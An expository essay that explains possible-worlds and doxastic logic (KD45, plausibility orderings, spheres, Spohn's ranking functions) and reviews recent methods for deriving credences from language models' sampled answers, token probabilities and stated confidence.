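# Possible-Worlds and Doxastic Logic as Accounts of What Language Models Believe

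## How possible-worlds logic represents belief

Doxastic logic (from the Greek *doxa*, "opinion") is the logic of belief. It represents a believer by dividing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, into those that fit what the believer thinks and those that don't. Richer versions also rank the worlds by plausibility, so they can describe how opinions change. Philosophers and computer scientists developed this logic for people and idealised reasoners. Large language models are a new candidate for it because they answer questions about the world and anyone can ask them the same question as often as they like.

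Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and it answers "Paris" 97 times. The answers can differ because models pick their words partly at random. The count describes only the model's output. Before saying that the model believes Paris is the capital, one might also want it to accept what follows from that answer, or to act on it, for example by planning a trip to Paris for someone with business at a French ministry.

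Researchers who test models for deception need some account of what those models believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether behaviour is deceptive depends on what the model believes, and that the beliefs one might attribute to a model shift with context far more than those of a person or an animal. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that nobody can judge whether attributing beliefs to a model is useful without a formal account of what holding a belief implies. Doxastic logic is one such account.

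Other research tests whether models can reason about *other people's* beliefs. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on Moore's paradox (the oddity of saying "it is raining but I don't believe it"), cites two examples. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact, and Trott and colleagues (2026) studied false-belief reasoning in 41 models with freely downloadable parameters. Success or failure on such tests does not settle whether a model has beliefs of its own, since a dog presumably has beliefs about where its food is but few about what others believe.

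### Worlds and propositions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a possible world is a complete specification of only those features that matter in the context, so nobody has to describe a whole universe. With two statements at issue, four worlds are enough. Take an invented example, in which *p* stands for "Paris is the capital of France" and *q* for "the French parliament sits in Paris":

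- **w1**: *p* and *q* are both true, as they are in fact.
- **w2**: *p* is true and *q* is false. Paris is the capital but parliament sits elsewhere, much as Amsterdam is the Dutch capital while the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague.
- **w3**: *p* is false and *q* is true. Parliament sits in Paris, though another city is the capital.
- **w4**: *p* and *q* are both false.

A proposition is the set of worlds in which a statement is true. So *p* is {w1, w2}, *q* is {w1, w3}, "*p* and *q*" is their overlap, {w1}, and "*p* or *q*" is {w1, w2, w3}. Four worlds have sixteen subsets, so there are sixteen propositions, from the contradiction (the empty set) to the tautology (all four worlds). One proposition entails another when the first is a subset of the second.

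*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It maps a model's outputs to propositions about a set of worlds, rather than to the worlds themselves, to keep descriptions of a world separate from the world. This mapping gives the outputs content but doesn't establish whether the model believes it.

The use of possible worlds to represent belief goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka started from the idea that any propositional attitude, such as belief, divides the worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not. An agent then believes *p* exactly when *p* is true in every world compatible with what the agent believes.

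Suppose a believer is sure about the capital and has no view about parliament. The worlds compatible with its beliefs are w1 and w2. It believes *p*, which is true in both, but neither *q* nor its negation, because *q* is true in w1 and false in w2. Of the sixteen propositions, it believes the four that contain both worlds. If it then comes to think that parliament sits in Paris, only w1 remains, and it believes the eight propositions that contain w1.

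The clause would be circular as a definition of belief, because it uses the agent's beliefs to pick out the worlds and then uses the worlds to settle what the agent believes. It gives beliefs a structure once someone has found the right set of worlds by other means. With a language model, most of the difficulty lies in finding that set, and a hundred answers to one question do not by themselves form a set of worlds.

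### The axioms of KD45

Believers can also have beliefs about their own beliefs. To represent these, logicians let the set of compatible worlds vary from world to world. They draw an arrow from world w to world v when v is compatible with what the agent believes in w, and they call the set of arrows the accessibility relation. The formula Bφ, "the agent believes φ", is true at w when φ is true at every world that an arrow from w reaches. For the believer with no view about parliament, arrows run from each of the four worlds to w1 and w2 only.

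The standard logic of belief has four axioms about B. The first holds for any arrangement of arrows, and each of the other three matches a condition on the arrows. The letters φ and ψ stand for any statements, and the names of the axioms are historical labels.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (distribution) | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent that believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, believes ψ | None |
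| D (consistency) | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | An agent that believes φ does not also believe its negation | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 (positive introspection) | Bφ → BBφ | An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ | Transitive: if arrows lead from w to u and from u to v, one leads from w to v |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | An agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not | Euclidean: if arrows lead from w to u and from w to v, one leads from u to v |

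The system also includes ordinary propositional logic and a rule that the agent believes every theorem. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, Friedman and Halpern state the result that the theorems of KD45 are exactly the formulas that hold in every model whose arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean.

Seriality requires at least one arrow from every world. If a world had none, every statement would trivially be true at every world reached from it, and the agent there would believe everything, contradictions included. For axiom 4, suppose φ holds at every world that an arrow from w reaches. By transitivity, any world reached by two arrows in a row from w is also reached by one, so φ holds there too, and the agent believes that it believes φ. For axiom 5, suppose the agent does not believe *q* at w, because some arrow from w leads to a world v where *q* is false. By the Euclidean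 condition, every world that w points to also has an arrow to v. The agent therefore does not believe *q* at any of those worlds, so at w it believes that it does not believe *q*. In the example, the believer with no opinion about parliament believes that it has none.

Doxastic logic has no axiom stating that beliefs are true. If the actual world were w4, the arrows would still lead to w1 and w2, and the believer would be wrong about the capital. Knowledge, unlike belief, requires an arrow from each world back to itself. Hintikka considered this the defining difference between the two.

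Philosophers dispute some of these axioms. Axiom 5 is demanding because it requires an agent to recognize every case in which it lacks a belief. Hintikka argued against the corresponding principle for knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes KD4, the system without axiom 5, as the closest match to his view of belief. Wolfgang Lenzen also objected to axiom 4 for belief. Many computer scientists nevertheless use KD45, often for artificial agents that they assume reason perfectly about their own information. Language models are also artificial agents, but their developers did not design them to satisfy these axioms.

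### Ordering the worlds

A set of worlds describes what an agent believes at one moment but gives little guidance about how those beliefs change. Once the believer has come to think that parliament sits in Paris, w1 is the only world left. If it then receives reliable news that parliament sits elsewhere, no world in {w1} fits the news. The believer has to fall back on w2 or w4, and {w1} holds no information about which.

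*Revisable Justified Belief* (Baltag, Renne and Smets, 2015) defines a plausibility model as a set of worlds, a record of which statements are true in each, and a plausibility ordering ≤, where x ≤ y means that world x is at least as plausible as world y. In the logic's intended models, any two worlds can be compared, though they may tie, and every non-empty set of worlds has at least one most plausible member. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds.

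Let the believer order the four worlds like this, from most to least plausible:

w1 < w2 < w4 < w3

The actual arrangement, w1, comes first. The Dutch arrangement, with the capital in Paris but parliament in another city, comes second. A France with both its capital and its parliament outside Paris comes third, and one with only its parliament in Paris comes last. The believer believes *p* and *q* because both are true in w1.

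The ordering also determines conditional beliefs. An agent believes *q* conditional on *p* when *q* is true in all of the most plausible worlds where *p* is true. Conditional on parliament sitting elsewhere, the believer still believes that Paris is the capital, because w2 is more plausible than w4, the other world where parliament sits elsewhere. Conditional on Paris not being the capital, the believer gives up its belief about parliament too, because w4 is more plausible than w3, the other world where Paris is not the capital. Baltag and colleagues read a conditional belief as one the agent would hold after revising its opinions as little as possible to accept the condition. An ordinary belief is a belief conditional on a tautology.

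A conditional belief differs from a belief in an "if … then" statement as elementary logic defines it. In elementary logic, "if Paris is not the capital, parliament sits in Paris" is true whenever Paris is the capital, so the believer accepts the statement just because it believes *p*. Yet conditional on Paris not being the capital, it believes that parliament does not sit in Paris. To recover an ordering from a model's answers, researchers therefore have to test what the model answers under a supposition, rather than whether it agrees with a conditional sentence.

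Two believers can have all the same present beliefs but order the worlds differently. Another believer that placed w4 before w2 would also answer "Paris" when asked for the capital, but would drop that answer on hearing that parliament sits elsewhere. A count of 97 out of 100 does not capture this difference.

Friedman and Halpern observe that a single plausibility ordering cannot represent an agent that is unsure what is plausible. Their example is Alice, who does not know that it typically stays dry in San Francisco in summer. To describe her, they allow several plausibility measures at once, and they say that an agent believes a statement when it is more plausible than its negation on every measure the agent considers possible.

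### Systems of spheres

The same information has a geometrical form. A system of spheres is a collection of sets of worlds that meets these conditions:

- Of any two spheres, one contains the other.
- The innermost sphere is the set of worlds compatible with everything the agent believes.
- The outermost sphere contains all the worlds.
- For every proposition true in at least one world, there is a smallest sphere that contains a world where it is true.

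The last condition holds automatically when there are finitely many worlds. In the example, the spheres are {w1}, {w1, w2}, {w1, w2, w4} and the full set of four. Each sphere after the first adds the next most plausible world, or several worlds if they tie.

To work out what the believer thinks after accepting a new statement, we move outwards to the first sphere that contains worlds where the statement is true, and keep only those worlds. The first two spheres contain no worlds where "Paris is not the capital" is true. The third contains w4, so w4 becomes the only compatible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* credits this construction to Grove's *Two modellings for theory change* (1988). Grove also proved that it agrees with AGM, the standard theory of rational belief change.

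The philosopher David Lewis had earlier used spheres to explain the meaning of sentences such as "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". His spheres measure how similar other worlds are to one given world. Segerberg (2006) notes in *Fallbacks and push-ons* that this reading suits belief badly, and prefers a proposal by Lindström and Rabinowicz in which each sphere stands for a theory. The innermost sphere stands for the strongest theory, which contains the agent's current beliefs, and the wider spheres stand for weaker theories.

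### Ranking functions

An ordering shows which of two worlds is more plausible but not by how much. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn added numbers. A negative ranking function, written κ (kappa), assigns to each proposition a degree of *disbelief*: a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, give two axioms:

1. κ(W) = 0 and κ(∅) = ∞. The tautology has no disbelief at all and the contradiction has the maximum.
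2. κ(A ∪ B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}. The disbelief in "A or B" equals the disbelief in whichever of the two the agent finds easier to accept.

An agent believes A when κ(not-A) > 0, that is, when it disbelieves not-A to some degree. If A and not-A both have rank 0, the agent suspends judgment, so rank 0 for A means only that the agent does not disbelieve A.

One assignment of ranks that fits the ordering is κ(w1) = 0, κ(w2) = 1, κ(w4) = 2 and κ(w3) = 3. The second axiom then determines the rank of every other proposition. "Paris is not the capital" is {w3, w4}, so its rank is the smaller of 3 and 2, which is 2. "Parliament does not sit in Paris" is {w2, w4}, with rank 1. So the believer holds both *p* and *q*, but holds *p* more firmly.

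The conditional rank of B given A is κ(B | A) = κ(A ∩ B) − κ(A). Given that Paris is not the capital, the rank of "parliament sits in Paris" is 3 − 2 = 1. Because this rank is above zero, the believer, under that condition, disbelieves that parliament sits in Paris. The ordering already showed this disbelief, but the rank also measures its strength.

It also makes repeated revision possible. When news arrives, the believer keeps the differences in rank among the worlds that fit the news, keeps the differences among the worlds that do not, and shifts the two groups against each other by an amount that reflects how firmly it accepts the news. Suppose the believer accepts, with firmness 1, that Paris is not the capital, and later accepts with the same firmness that it is the capital after all:

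| World | Rank at the start | After "not the capital" | After "the capital after all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (capital, parliament) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w2 (capital only) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| w3 (parliament only) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| w4 (neither) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

After the first piece of news, the believer thinks that neither the capital nor parliament is in Paris. The second restores both original beliefs, although neither piece of news mentioned parliament. Revising a sphere system gives a new set of compatible worlds but no new spheres around it, so the next revision needs a further rule to supply them, whereas ranks carry over from one revision to the next.

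Kern-Isberner and colleagues report that someone could in principle measure an agent's ranks from its behaviour, which counts against seeing ranks as arbitrary numbers. If the way the agent gives up beliefs one after another conforms to the theory, that behaviour fixes all its ranks, up to a choice of unit. The result assumes an agent that already conforms, and it was not developed with language models in mind.

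Ranks also somewhat resemble inverted probabilities, and much of the mathematics is similar, with the minimum of ranks replacing the sum of probabilities. But Kern-Isberner and colleagues reject defining belief as high probability, because two statements can each be very probable while their conjunction is less so, and a fixed threshold can then admit both statements and exclude the conjunction. Ranks avoid this problem. Even if belief in A requires κ(not-A) to exceed some number z, so that only firmer convictions count, the resulting beliefs are consistent and logically closed. A frequency of 97 in 100 behaves like a probability, and no simple conversion turns it into a rank.

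### What the logic idealises

In all these versions, an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. This is closure under logic, and philosophers call the difficulty it creates the problem of logical omniscience. Closure follows directly from Hintikka's clause, because if *p* is true in every compatible world, and *r* is true wherever *p* is, then *r* is also true in every compatible world. The requirement becomes more demanding as statements are added, since each one doubles the number of worlds, and twenty statements give more than a million. Someone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem that follows from them. Hintikka saw the problem at once and wrote that a person who knows *p* may fail to see that *p* entails *q*.

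The other idealisation is that wording makes no difference to belief. Sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so an agent cannot believe one and doubt the other. That seems right for "Paris is the capital" and "it is not the case that Paris is not the capital", but wrong for two long formulas whose equivalence takes a page to prove.

People do not meet such standards, at least where researchers have looked. In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) asked participants in six experiments to state ranks of disbelief directly. Participants followed the rule against disbelieving both a statement and its negation in every task except a lottery. For "A or B", however, they averaged the two ranks instead of taking the smaller one. Someone who gives A rank 2 and B rank 6 would then give "A or B" a rank of about 4, and so disbelieve it more than A alone,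 even though "A or B" is true whenever A is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* cites earlier findings that language models also fall short, because the probabilities they express break the axioms of probability.

Some logicians changed the models in response. Hintikka later allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has not noticed. Others kept the models but reinterpreted them. The philosopher Isaac Levi took a closed set of beliefs to contain what an agent is *committed* to believing, whether or not it lives up to the commitment. Kern-Isberner and colleagues hold that closure makes sense only for belief as a disposition, since nobody's passing thoughts are closed under logic. Levi's reading is hard to apply to language models. It implies that a language model that answers "Paris" and then denies an obvious consequence has broken a commitment,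 but it is far from clear that a language model can make one.

*Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* questions the approach behind these repairs. It argues that a theory of knowledge first needs a criterion for measuring what someone knows, and that when we start from a logic that yields omniscience and then adjust it, it is unclear what the adjustments are meant to achieve. The objection applies equally to belief.

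### Stalnaker's defence of worlds

In *Inquiry*, the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1984) offered a criterion for belief that also gives a reason to accept both idealisations. He contrasts a "linguistic" picture of the mind with a "pragmatic" one. On the linguistic picture, to believe something is to have a sentence, or something like one, stored in the head. On the pragmatic picture, belief is a state that guides action, and to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires in a world where *p* and one's other beliefs were true. Causal links between the believer and its surroundings also help to determine what the belief is about.

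If belief is a state that guides action, sets of worlds are the natural way to describe its content. Whether an action succeeds depends on how things are, however anyone would describe them. Believing either of two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds therefore guides action in the same way, so they express the same belief. Closure has a similar explanation. Frank Ramsey compared belief to a map by which we steer, and a map that shows the bridge north of the church needs no separate entry to show that the church is south of the bridge.

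The hard cases are people who act differently on equivalent sentences, such as a student who writes down one formula in an exam and crosses out its equivalent. Stalnaker replies that the student is ignorant about language, because they don't know which proposition the formula expresses. This works well for unfamiliar notation but less well for a long proof, where someone can understand every symbol in a formula and still not know that it is a theorem.

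This difficulty is greater for language models. A person's belief about Paris affects which train tickets they buy and how they address envelopes, as well as what they say. A language model mostly produces text in response to text, so the wording of a question is part of the situation in which it acts. If two equivalent wordings get different answers, an observer cannot easily dismiss the difference as merely verbal. Models that work as agents, booking travel or running programs, provide more of the evidence that Stalnaker's account relies on.

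Stalnaker also offered a way to represent believers who fail to combine the things they believe. One believer can be in several belief states at once, each consistent and closed under logic, with different states guiding action in different situations. A person may rely on one fact at work and on another at home and never combine them. A model that answers differently in different contexts could be described the same way. But if every question had a separate belief state, any pattern of answers would count as consistent and closed, and attributing beliefs would no longer help anyone predict the next answer.

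## Turning sampled answers into probabilities of propositions

### From next tokens to answers

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, a language model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because this procedure, called sampling, is random, an unchanged model can answer the same question with "Paris" 97 times and something else three times.

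The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, written T, which the user chooses. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the standard formula. The network first computes a score x for each token, and the probability of token k is then

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 "Paris" has probability 0.9 and "Lyon" has 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and "Paris" rises to 0.99. At T = 2 they shrink to 3 to 1, and "Paris" falls to 0.75. Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. At T = 1 with p = 0.8, the model would answer "Paris" every time. So an answer distribution, meaning the probabilities with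 which a model gives each distinct answer to a fixed prompt, depends on the settings as well as the model.

What an answer's probability measures also depends on how developers trained the model. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters until its probabilities match, as closely as possible, how text continues in a huge collection of documents. The probability of "Paris" then estimates how often text like the prompt continues with "Paris". Developers have also fine-tuned most models that people talk to. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to earn higher ones. After fine-tuning, the probability of "Paris" also reflects whatever the raters rewarded, which may include truthfulness, helpfulness or brevity. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues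 (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think the difference between pre-training and fine-tuning determines which models can have beliefs, because they hold that a belief must aim at truth.

In both kinds of model, the probabilities belong to strings of tokens, whereas beliefs concern propositions. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition, between 0 and 1, a credence. A string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore have different probabilities, although they express the same proposition when they answer the same question. Longer strings also tend to have lower probabilities. A string of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014, which doesn't indicate that the model doubts what the string says.

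### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way across this gap, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and build a credence from its next-token probabilities in three steps:

1. **Take the probability of "yes".** This is usually too low, because the model can agree in other words.
2. **Add up the probabilities of all assenting replies**, such as "yes", "yeah", "indeed" and "I couldn't agree more". The total is as(*p*). It is still too low if the model sometimes evades the question, for instance by replying that it can't address such issues.
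3. **Add up the probabilities of all dissenting replies** in the same way to get ds(*p*), and take assent as a share of the two: cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Suppose we ask a model whether the French parliament sits in Paris. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and other assenting replies a total of 0.1, so as(*p*) is 0.6. Dissenting replies get 0.2, and evasions get the remaining 0.2. The credence is the assenting share of the probability that remains after excluding evasions, which is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

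Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so Hofweber and colleagues also suggest an approximation that counts only "yes" and "no". If every dissenting answer in the example were "no", this would give 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. They leave the accuracy of the approximation for any given model to be tested by experiment.

The third step removes evasions from the result, so a model that evaded the question 98% of the time, assented 1.5% and dissented 0.5% would also get a credence of 0.75. Ignoring evasions is reasonable if they come from training in caution. It is less reasonable if the model evades because nothing in it favours either answer, which in doxastic logic would count as having no belief either way.

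It is harder to decide how to count hedged replies. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies that report the model's own confidence, such as "I am quite sure that *p*" or "it is doubtful". They want to ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence, and that question would be partly circular if those expressions had helped determine the credence. Keeling and Street consider the same three steps under other names and reject the last one because it leaves out these replies. They argue that "yes" is counted and "triangle" ignored because "yes" expresses an attitude to the proposition, but "probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes too. They also see no obvious way to count such words, since a 12% probability of replying "probably" combines two different scales of confidence.

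Excluding hedged answers can noticeably change the credence. If the 0.2 that went to evasions in the example had gone to "probably" instead, counting it as assent would raise the credence from 0.75 to 0.8. If it had gone to "probably not", counting it as dissent would lower the credence to 0.6. Hofweber and colleagues have a good reason to exclude these answers, but doing so works best for models that rarely hedge.

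They also restrict the measure to what they call revealed belief, the belief a model shows in its answers to questions. The measure fails for a model that can lie, because such a model may answer "no" to something it believes. Researchers therefore can't use it to study deception unless other evidence shows that the model is answering sincerely.

The definition assigns a credence to each proposition separately. The credences in *p* and in its negation come from two different questions, so they need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues regard adding up to 1 as a standard of rationality that a model may fail to meet. One could also ask about each of the four worlds in the French example ("Is it the case that Paris is the capital and parliament sits elsewhere?"), but the definition does not ensure that those four credences add up to 1 either.

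### Grouping the answers to an open question

A yes-or-no question states a proposition, but with an open question, such as "What is the capital of France?", the proposition comes from the model's answer. Researchers can sample many answers to an open question, group those that mean the same, and treat each group's share of the answers as the probability of the proposition it expresses.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes this in terms of possible worlds. Exactly one answer is correct in each world, so the possible answers divide the worlds into non-overlapping sets that together cover every world. This division is a question partition. In the French example, "Paris" corresponds to {w1, w2} and all other cities together to {w3, w4}, so 97 answers of "Paris" out of 100 would give the first set a probability of 0.97 and the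 second 0.03.

This does not yet give a probability for each world. Suppose that 90 out of 100 answers to a second question place parliament in Paris. The probability of w1, where both statements are true, could be anything from 0.87 to 0.90. To find the exact value, we would have to ask about both statements in a single question.

The method needs questions with a single correct answer. If someone asks a model to name a French city, its answers will vary because "Lyon" and "Nice" are both correct, not because it is in doubt. Researchers also have to decide how to treat refusals. Matta and colleagues exclude refusals and incomplete answers, much as the Minimal Assent Connection excludes evasions, and compute each answer's share of the rest.

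Most methods of grouping come from work on semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed to detect answers that a model has made up. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a procedure that takes the sampled answers one by one and adds each to an existing group if the answer and some member of that group entail each other. Otherwise the answer starts a new group. The entropy is then −Σ P(C) log P(C), summed over the groups C. It is zero when all the answers fall in one group and largest when they spread evenly over many. Credences require only the group probabilities P(C).

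Two-way entailment is the right test in principle, because two sentences entail each other exactly when they are true in the same worlds. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) points out that the test has to take the question into account. "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as an answer to a question about the capital of France, it means that Paris is the capital of France.

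In practice, another language model judges whether one answer entails another, and it makes mistakes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares two-way entailment with human annotations and reports agreement on 80 to 89% of answer pairs, depending on the judge and the test. Other methods measure similarity instead of entailment. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75, a cut-off that native speakers helped to choose. But similar answers can differ in meaning. For example, "Paris is the capital" and "Paris is not the capital" share nearly all their words but contradict each other.

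Using sampled answers also requires deciding how to count hedges. The grouping prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore them, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" counts fully towards Paris. The Minimal Assent Connection would exclude a comparable reply to a yes-or-no question. The two methods can therefore produce different credences for a model that hedges often, even if its underlying tendencies are the same.

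### Dividing the question more finely

Grouping also settles how fine the partition is. According to *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two-way entailment tends to separate answers when one of them adds a correct detail. Suppose someone asks where the lower house of the French parliament sits, and 100 sampled answers come out as follows:

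| Answer | Count | Group by two-way entailment | Group by city |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Paris | 35 | A | Paris |
| In the Palais Bourbon in Paris | 25 | B | Paris |
| In Versailles | 40 | C | Versailles |

Grouping the answers by two-way entailment makes Versailles the largest group, with 0.40, while grouping them by city makes Paris the largest, with 0.60. The entailment groups also don't form a partition, because the first two answers can both be true. Grouping answers by meaning ensures that each group expresses one proposition, but not that the propositions exclude each other.

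A proper partition can still be finer or coarser. If every answer in the table had named a building, dividing by building would split the 0.60 for Paris among several smaller probabilities, and an answer in Versailles might again be the most probable. Both divisions are acceptable because they correspond to different questions. But "the model's most probable answer" has a meaning only once the question is chosen, and that choice also affects any rule that turns high probability into full belief.

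### Three claims about credences

These steps produce numbers, but don't establish that they measure degrees of belief. Keeling and Street divide the question of whether the numbers do into three claims.

Their first claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. These researchers support their attributions with experiments, which suggests they think there is a fact to discover. Many also say they want honest models. Honesty requires comparing what a model states with what it thinks, since a model could produce well-calibrated numbers merely by imitating a careful person. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats three different measures of uncertainty as measures of the model's belief. But Matta and colleagues use credence only as an ideal against which to test a model's behaviour, and they do not assume that the model has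 any.

The second claim is that models may plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street set aside a model's own reports, because training on human text would produce such reports whether or not the model had credences. They give more weight to the argument that credences best explain some abilities, such as navigating a simulated environment from written feedback, but statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Internal activity that correlates with truth adds a little evidence, but it could in principle belong to some state other than belief.

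Keeling and Street's third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not detect them. This claim is the most important one for building a set of worlds from answers. They examine three techniques: the frequency of sampled answers, the confidence a model states when asked, and token probabilities. Other researchers have tested all three much more thoroughly since Keeling and Street wrote in 2024.

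### Sampling frequencies

Keeling and Street's first worry about sampling is that users can change the frequencies by changing the settings. They suggest solving this by setting T to 1, the usual value in training, and turning off top-p filtering by setting p to 1. Not all researchers do this; Matta and colleagues, for instance, sampled at T = 0.5, which favours the likelier tokens.

Matta and colleagues' deeper worry is that nobody had explained why the frequencies of sampled answers should reflect credences at all. They call this assumption "sampling faithfulness" and note that earlier researchers usually made it without saying so. The randomness of sampling comes from the procedure for picking tokens, and it need not match the uncertainty about the world that a credence expresses.

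Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give part of the missing explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where its most common answer makes up 70% of its samples. Suppose a pre-trained model were right on only 60% of those questions. It could then predict its training text better by making every version of its most common answer slightly less likely. Training should produce such a simple improvement, provided the model can in effect estimate how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing one.

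Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, with 50 samples per question at T = 1. Pre-trained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, but many fine-tuned models were overconfident. In one family of models, a version fine-tuned on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on people's preferences made calibration much worse. Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration. When a pre-trained model reasoned before answering school mathematics problems, its most common answer was almost always correct but made up a much smaller share of the samples than that accuracy would justify.

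These results fit poorly with Hofweber and colleagues' view that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs but fine-tuned models might, because sampling frequencies behave more like credences in pre-trained models than in fine-tuned ones. The mechanism also explains why frequencies track accuracy, which is different from tracking belief. As Matta and colleagues observe, a score that equalled the model's overall accuracy on every question would be perfectly calibrated but carry no information about any particular question.

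### Token probabilities

For one-token answers sampled at temperature 1 without filtering, sampling frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of samples grows. Credences calculated with the Minimal Assent Connection therefore agree too. For example, a model that assents 60 times, dissents 20 times and evades 20 times in 100 samples gets a credence of about 0.75 by either method. This agreement is not independent evidence that either method measures belief. The results can differ when answers are longer, or when researchers read the probabilities after a different prompt.

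In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that the probability a model assigns to an answer can depend heavily on the prompt. They had five models answer questions from four datasets, then kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Their token score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, while for stated confidence it stayed at 0.702. The token score therefore looked worse than stated confidence after the bare question and better after the original prompt.

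Wording mattered more than the answer's position in the prompt. The effect was also much smaller for most of the models when they chose a letter from a list of options. This is mildly encouraging for the Minimal Assent Connection, which also relies on short replies of a known type, though Kim and Kang did not test it. Keeling and Street's objection still applies to it, because "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can give different probabilities, and neither is the uniquely correct question to ask.

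### Stated confidence

A model can also give a number when someone asks how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that this number is randomly sampled, so a single report can differ from whatever credence the model has. Averaging many reports would reduce the noise but would not show that the average is a credence.

Models' stated confidence often differs from the other measures. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals in 23 versions of open models: token probabilities, the frequency of answers over ten samples, stated percentages, and hedging words, converted to probabilities using people's judgments. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst. Fine-tuning to follow instructions worsened the calibration of token probabilities and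 frequencies but improved that of stated confidence. Some models stated less than 25% confidence in their choice among four options, which cannot be a coherent credence in the most likely answer when one of the four must be correct. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little or no correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities for two models.

Matta and colleagues reached a different ranking. For the reasoning model they studied most closely, sampling frequencies did far better than stated confidence, and also better than the probability of "true" when they asked the model to check its own answer. Their ranking conflicts with that of Terranova and colleagues partly because "token probability" can mean either the probability of choosing option B or the probability of calling one's own answer true. Stated confidence and the true-or-false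 check clustered near the extremes. When Matta and colleagues added up the stated confidence in all the different answers to one question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, which means the model was close to certain of several incompatible answers. Sampling frequencies always add up to 1 because they are shares of a total, so this doesn't count in favor of using them.

These results at least partly support Keeling and Street's doubts, because three measures that disagree this much cannot all accurately measure one credence. They do not show which measures are inaccurate, because most of these studies score a measure by how well it predicts *correct* answers, while a good measure of belief should also reveal mistaken beliefs.

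*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) separates a model's commitment to an answer from the answer's correctness. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that did not reason before answering, stated confidence predicted this decision clearly better than it predicted the answer's correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision but was nearly useless for predicting correctness.

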